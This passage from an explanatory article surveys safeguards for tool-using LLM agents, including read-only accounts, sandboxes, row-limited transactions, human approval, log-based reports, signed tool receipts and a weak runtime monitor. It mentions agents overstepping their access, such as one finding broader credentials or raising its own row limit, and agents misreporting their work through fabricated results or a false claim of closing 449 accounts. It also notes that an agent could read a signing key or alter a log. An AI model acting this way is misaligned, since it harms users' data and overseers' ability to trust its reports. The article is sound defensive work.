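| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

Blocking calls with StateMirror saved about 16 percent of the time and 12 percent of the tokens, but it didn't help the agent solve more tasks. Most of the calls it blocks would have failed visibly anyway. A command that deletes the wrong folder still passes StateMirror's check if that folder exists.

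Developers could add conditions for dangerous commands, such as "this folder contains no links to other places" or "this address does not belong to the live database", but they would have to anticipate the danger. *AgentSpec*, which Shan and colleagues contrast with their own work, takes this approach by checking calls against user-written safety rules.

### Checking where a value came from

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* suggests catching wrong values that pass a schema check by comparing a call's arguments with details in the user's request, such as the city or patient it names. A check of this kind separated the study's altered calls from its unaltered ones. But the study's design partly ensured this result, because the researchers had altered the same values that the check compares.

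In some cases the model doesn't need to write the value. For example, a shop can remove `customer_id` from its refund tool's schema and have the harness fill it in from the customer's login, so the model cannot specify another customer's account. This works for identity and permissions, which the software already has, but not for details that only the user can supply.

### Permissions and isolation

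An instruction not to delete anything depends on the model following it. A database enforces permissions even if the model is mistaken. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can create a read-only account for an agent like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders TO shop_reader;
```

If the agent uses this account to delete from `customers`, PostgreSQL returns a permission error, but it will still run a `SELECT` that counts the wrong customers.

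An agent that has to write to a database can use a separate account for that step, limited to the table and operation it needs. Access tokens can be limited in the same way. But narrow credentials don't help if the agent can find broader ones, as PocketOS's agent did.

A *sandbox* isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer. It might contain a copy of the project but not the user's home directory, passwords or other projects. Inside one, the command that wiped most of a user's Mac would have deleted only the sandbox's home directory. Network restrictions can limit package installation to an approved list, which stops an invented package name from leading to malware.

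A sandbox doesn't protect anything the developer connects to it. If it includes the live project folder or a password for the live database, the agent can damage the folder or the database from inside the sandbox. Having the agent work on a copy is safer, provided that someone reviews the changes before merging them into the original.

### Testing a deletion before it becomes permanent

A database *transaction* groups changes so that they all take effect or none do. This makes it possible to run a deletion, count the affected rows and undo it if the number is too high. The earlier example of the invented status code shows how. A shop has 1,000 customers, of whom 60 are inactive, and the manager expects to delete a few dozen. In PostgreSQL, a harness could wrap the agent's faulty statement like this:

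```sql
DO $$
DECLARE
  n integer;
BEGIN
  DELETE FROM customers WHERE status <> 'active';
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n > 100 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Limit is 100 rows, but % matched', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
```

The stored codes are `A` and `I`, so all 1,000 rows match. The count exceeds 100, so PostgreSQL raises an error and no customers are deleted. The correct condition, `status = 'I'`, would delete 60 rows and pass.

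The limit has to come from the manager or a fixed rule. If the agent sets it by counting the rows that match its faulty condition, it will get 1,000 and may raise the limit to fit. A row limit also misses errors that affect the expected number of rows, such as deleting 60 active customers instead of the 60 inactive ones. PostgreSQL's count leaves out rows that an `ON DELETE CASCADE` rule deletes from other tables, so those need a separate check.

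Transactions cover only what the database controls. Rolling one back cannot unsend an email or restore a file. For files, some programs offer a *dry run*, which shows what a command would do without doing it:

```sh
git clean -n
```

`git clean --dry-run` lists the untracked files that Git would remove. `rm` and `mv` have no such option, and a script that an agent writes has one only if the agent includes it.

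The September deletion of 48,000 files shows how a dry run could help. A preview of the agent's script would have listed 55,550 files, while an independent count that didn't follow the links would have found only the 7,332 that belonged to the old copy. The agent or harness would have had this reason to stop only if it had compared the two numbers. A preview based on the same false assumption as the script would have looked consistent.

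### Human approval and separate backups

A harness can pause before a risky call and ask a person to approve it. This works only if that person reads the request, understands it and has enough information to spot the mistake.

Research on browser warnings gives indirect evidence about how people respond to requests to approve an agent's work. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past about 70 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate but only about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Firefox users clicked past about a third of certificate warnings. People therefore heeded many warnings, and how often they did so varied with the warning and the browser. The study recorded clicks, so it doesn't show how carefully people read the warnings, and approving an agent's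 work is a different task.

Approval requests are harder to read carefully when an agent makes them often. If 1 request in 500 is harmful, someone who approves everything will be right 99.8 percent of the time and may see no reason to read more closely. A harness can prompt less often by running read-only calls without approval and asking only before calls that are hard to undo.

The content of the prompt matters too. A manager may not notice that `status <> 'active'` is wrong but would probably question a prompt like this:

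```text
Delete 1,000 of 1,000 customers?
```

The harness has to run the count itself to show that number. If it displays the agent's summary instead, the prompt may repeat the agent's mistake and describe the deletion as limited to inactive customers.

Backups help when every earlier check has failed, if they are stored in an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach. A mandatory delay before deletion protects them even from someone with valid credentials. Staff also need to practise restoring backups, since an incomplete or outdated one may look fine until someone needs it. Backups cannot undo a payment or make up for lost working time.

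### Reports based on the execution log

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports that many fabricated tool results arose because the harness accepted a tool call and a final answer together, then discarded the call. It suggests using the model's built-in calling format, making the model stop writing after a call, or rejecting a final answer that follows a call the harness hasn't run. These fixes remove an opportunity to invent a result, but a model can still misreport one it has received.

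For routine facts, the harness can write the report from its log. In the earlier example of the agent that falsely reported closing 449 accounts, software could have counted the service's responses and produced this summary:

```text
Requests: 449. Closed: 412. Refused because of unpaid balances: 37.
```

The model can add an explanation, but it shouldn't be able to change the numbers.

The harness can apply the same principle to other claims by requiring evidence of execution. For example, before an agent can report that its tests passed, the log would have to contain a successful test run after the last code change. This is easier to enforce if the agent reports completion through a form with fixed fields, because software can match each field to a log entry. Checking free text requires a detector, such as those trained on *ToolHACE*, and detectors can make mistakes.

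### Signed tool receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a stricter form of evidence. After each call, the software that ran the tool creates a receipt and gives the model the receipt's ID along with the output. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some facts from the output. It also contains *hashes* of the input and output, which are short codes computed from the text. Changing even one character changes the hash.

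The software then signs the receipt with a secret key $K$:

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{id},\ \text{tool},\ \text{hash}_{\text{in}},\ \text{hash}_{\text{out}},\ \text{time}).$$

HMAC is a standard method for computing a code that someone without the key cannot produce. The model has no access to the key, so it cannot create a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. If an agent reports that it found three emails but cites a receipt number that doesn't exist, the harness can reject the claim.

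A valid receipt shows that a call ran, but not that it was the right call or that the agent described the result correctly. An agent could search the wrong mailbox, receive a genuine receipt and report the wrong emails. The signature formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, so a checker should compare them with the original output, which the hash protects.

If the harness keeps its own reliable log, it can detect an invented receipt number by looking it up. Signatures are useful when receipts pass through other systems or when an auditor needs to check them later. The key and the log have to be outside the agent's sandbox, because an agent with a shell on the same machine might otherwise read the key or alter the log.

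### A monitor that did no better than chance

A safeguard can appear to reduce errors just by withholding many answers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested a monitor that stopped a run after its second tool error and withheld any answer containing a number that did not appear in any observation. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5 percent of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 percent.

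Withholding answers at random would have achieved most of this. If a share $e$ of answers is wrong and the harness withholds a random share $a$, the share of tasks that still get a wrong answer is

$$e(1-a) = 0.558 \times (1 - 0.335) \approx 0.371.$$

Random withholding would thus have reduced wrong answers to 37.1 percent, and the monitor's choices accounted for only about 4 of the 23 points.

Even that advantage disappeared under better scoring. The study first scored answers by comparing their words with a short task description. It then rescored 475 tasks with the program that checks the whole run against the correct tool output. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of these tasks, and the agent had answered 100 of those wrongly in a separate run without the monitor. A random selection of 186 tasks would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. Results vary between runs, so this doesn't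 prove the monitor was worse than chance, but it gives no reason to think it was better.

The rule about numbers caused part of the problem because it raised false alarms over list numbering and parts of dates. Only 24 percent of the answers it withheld were wrong under the first scoring method. The monitor also could not detect a wrong argument if the call ran without an error, or a result the agent invented without calling a tool. Anyone testing a safeguard of this kind should therefore compare it with random withholding at the same rate.

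### Which measure catches which failure

| Measure | What it can catch or limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training to ask or change tools | Calls made despite missing details or unsuitable tools | Many errors with unfamiliar tool names |
| EscapeGuard | Tool and argument names written from habit | Most invented argument values |
| Schema check | Unknown tools, missing arguments and wrong data types | Plausible invented values |
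| Classifier on internal states | Some wrong tools and arguments | 38 to 47 percent of hallucinated calls in its tests |
| StateMirror | Missing files, packages and names in code | Commands aimed at the wrong existing file |
| Comparing values with their source | Invented account numbers and altered details | Misunderstandings of the request itself |
| Read-only account | Unwanted changes to the data | Wrong query results |
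| Transaction with a row limit | Changes to far too many rows | The wrong rows in a plausible number |
| Dry run | Deletions that reach unexpected files | Errors that the preview shares with the command |
| Sandbox | Damage outside the agent's workspace | Damage to anything connected to it |
| Human approval | Mistakes that are clear from the prompt | Errors hidden in a script, and prompts nobody reads |
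| Separate backups | Permanent loss of data | Lost working time, payments and sent messages |
| Report from the log | False claims about which calls succeeded | Wrong calls that succeeded |
| Signed receipts | Claims that cite a call that never ran | Real results that the agent misreports |
| Runtime monitor | Some runs with repeated tool errors | Wrong arguments that run, and results invented without a call |
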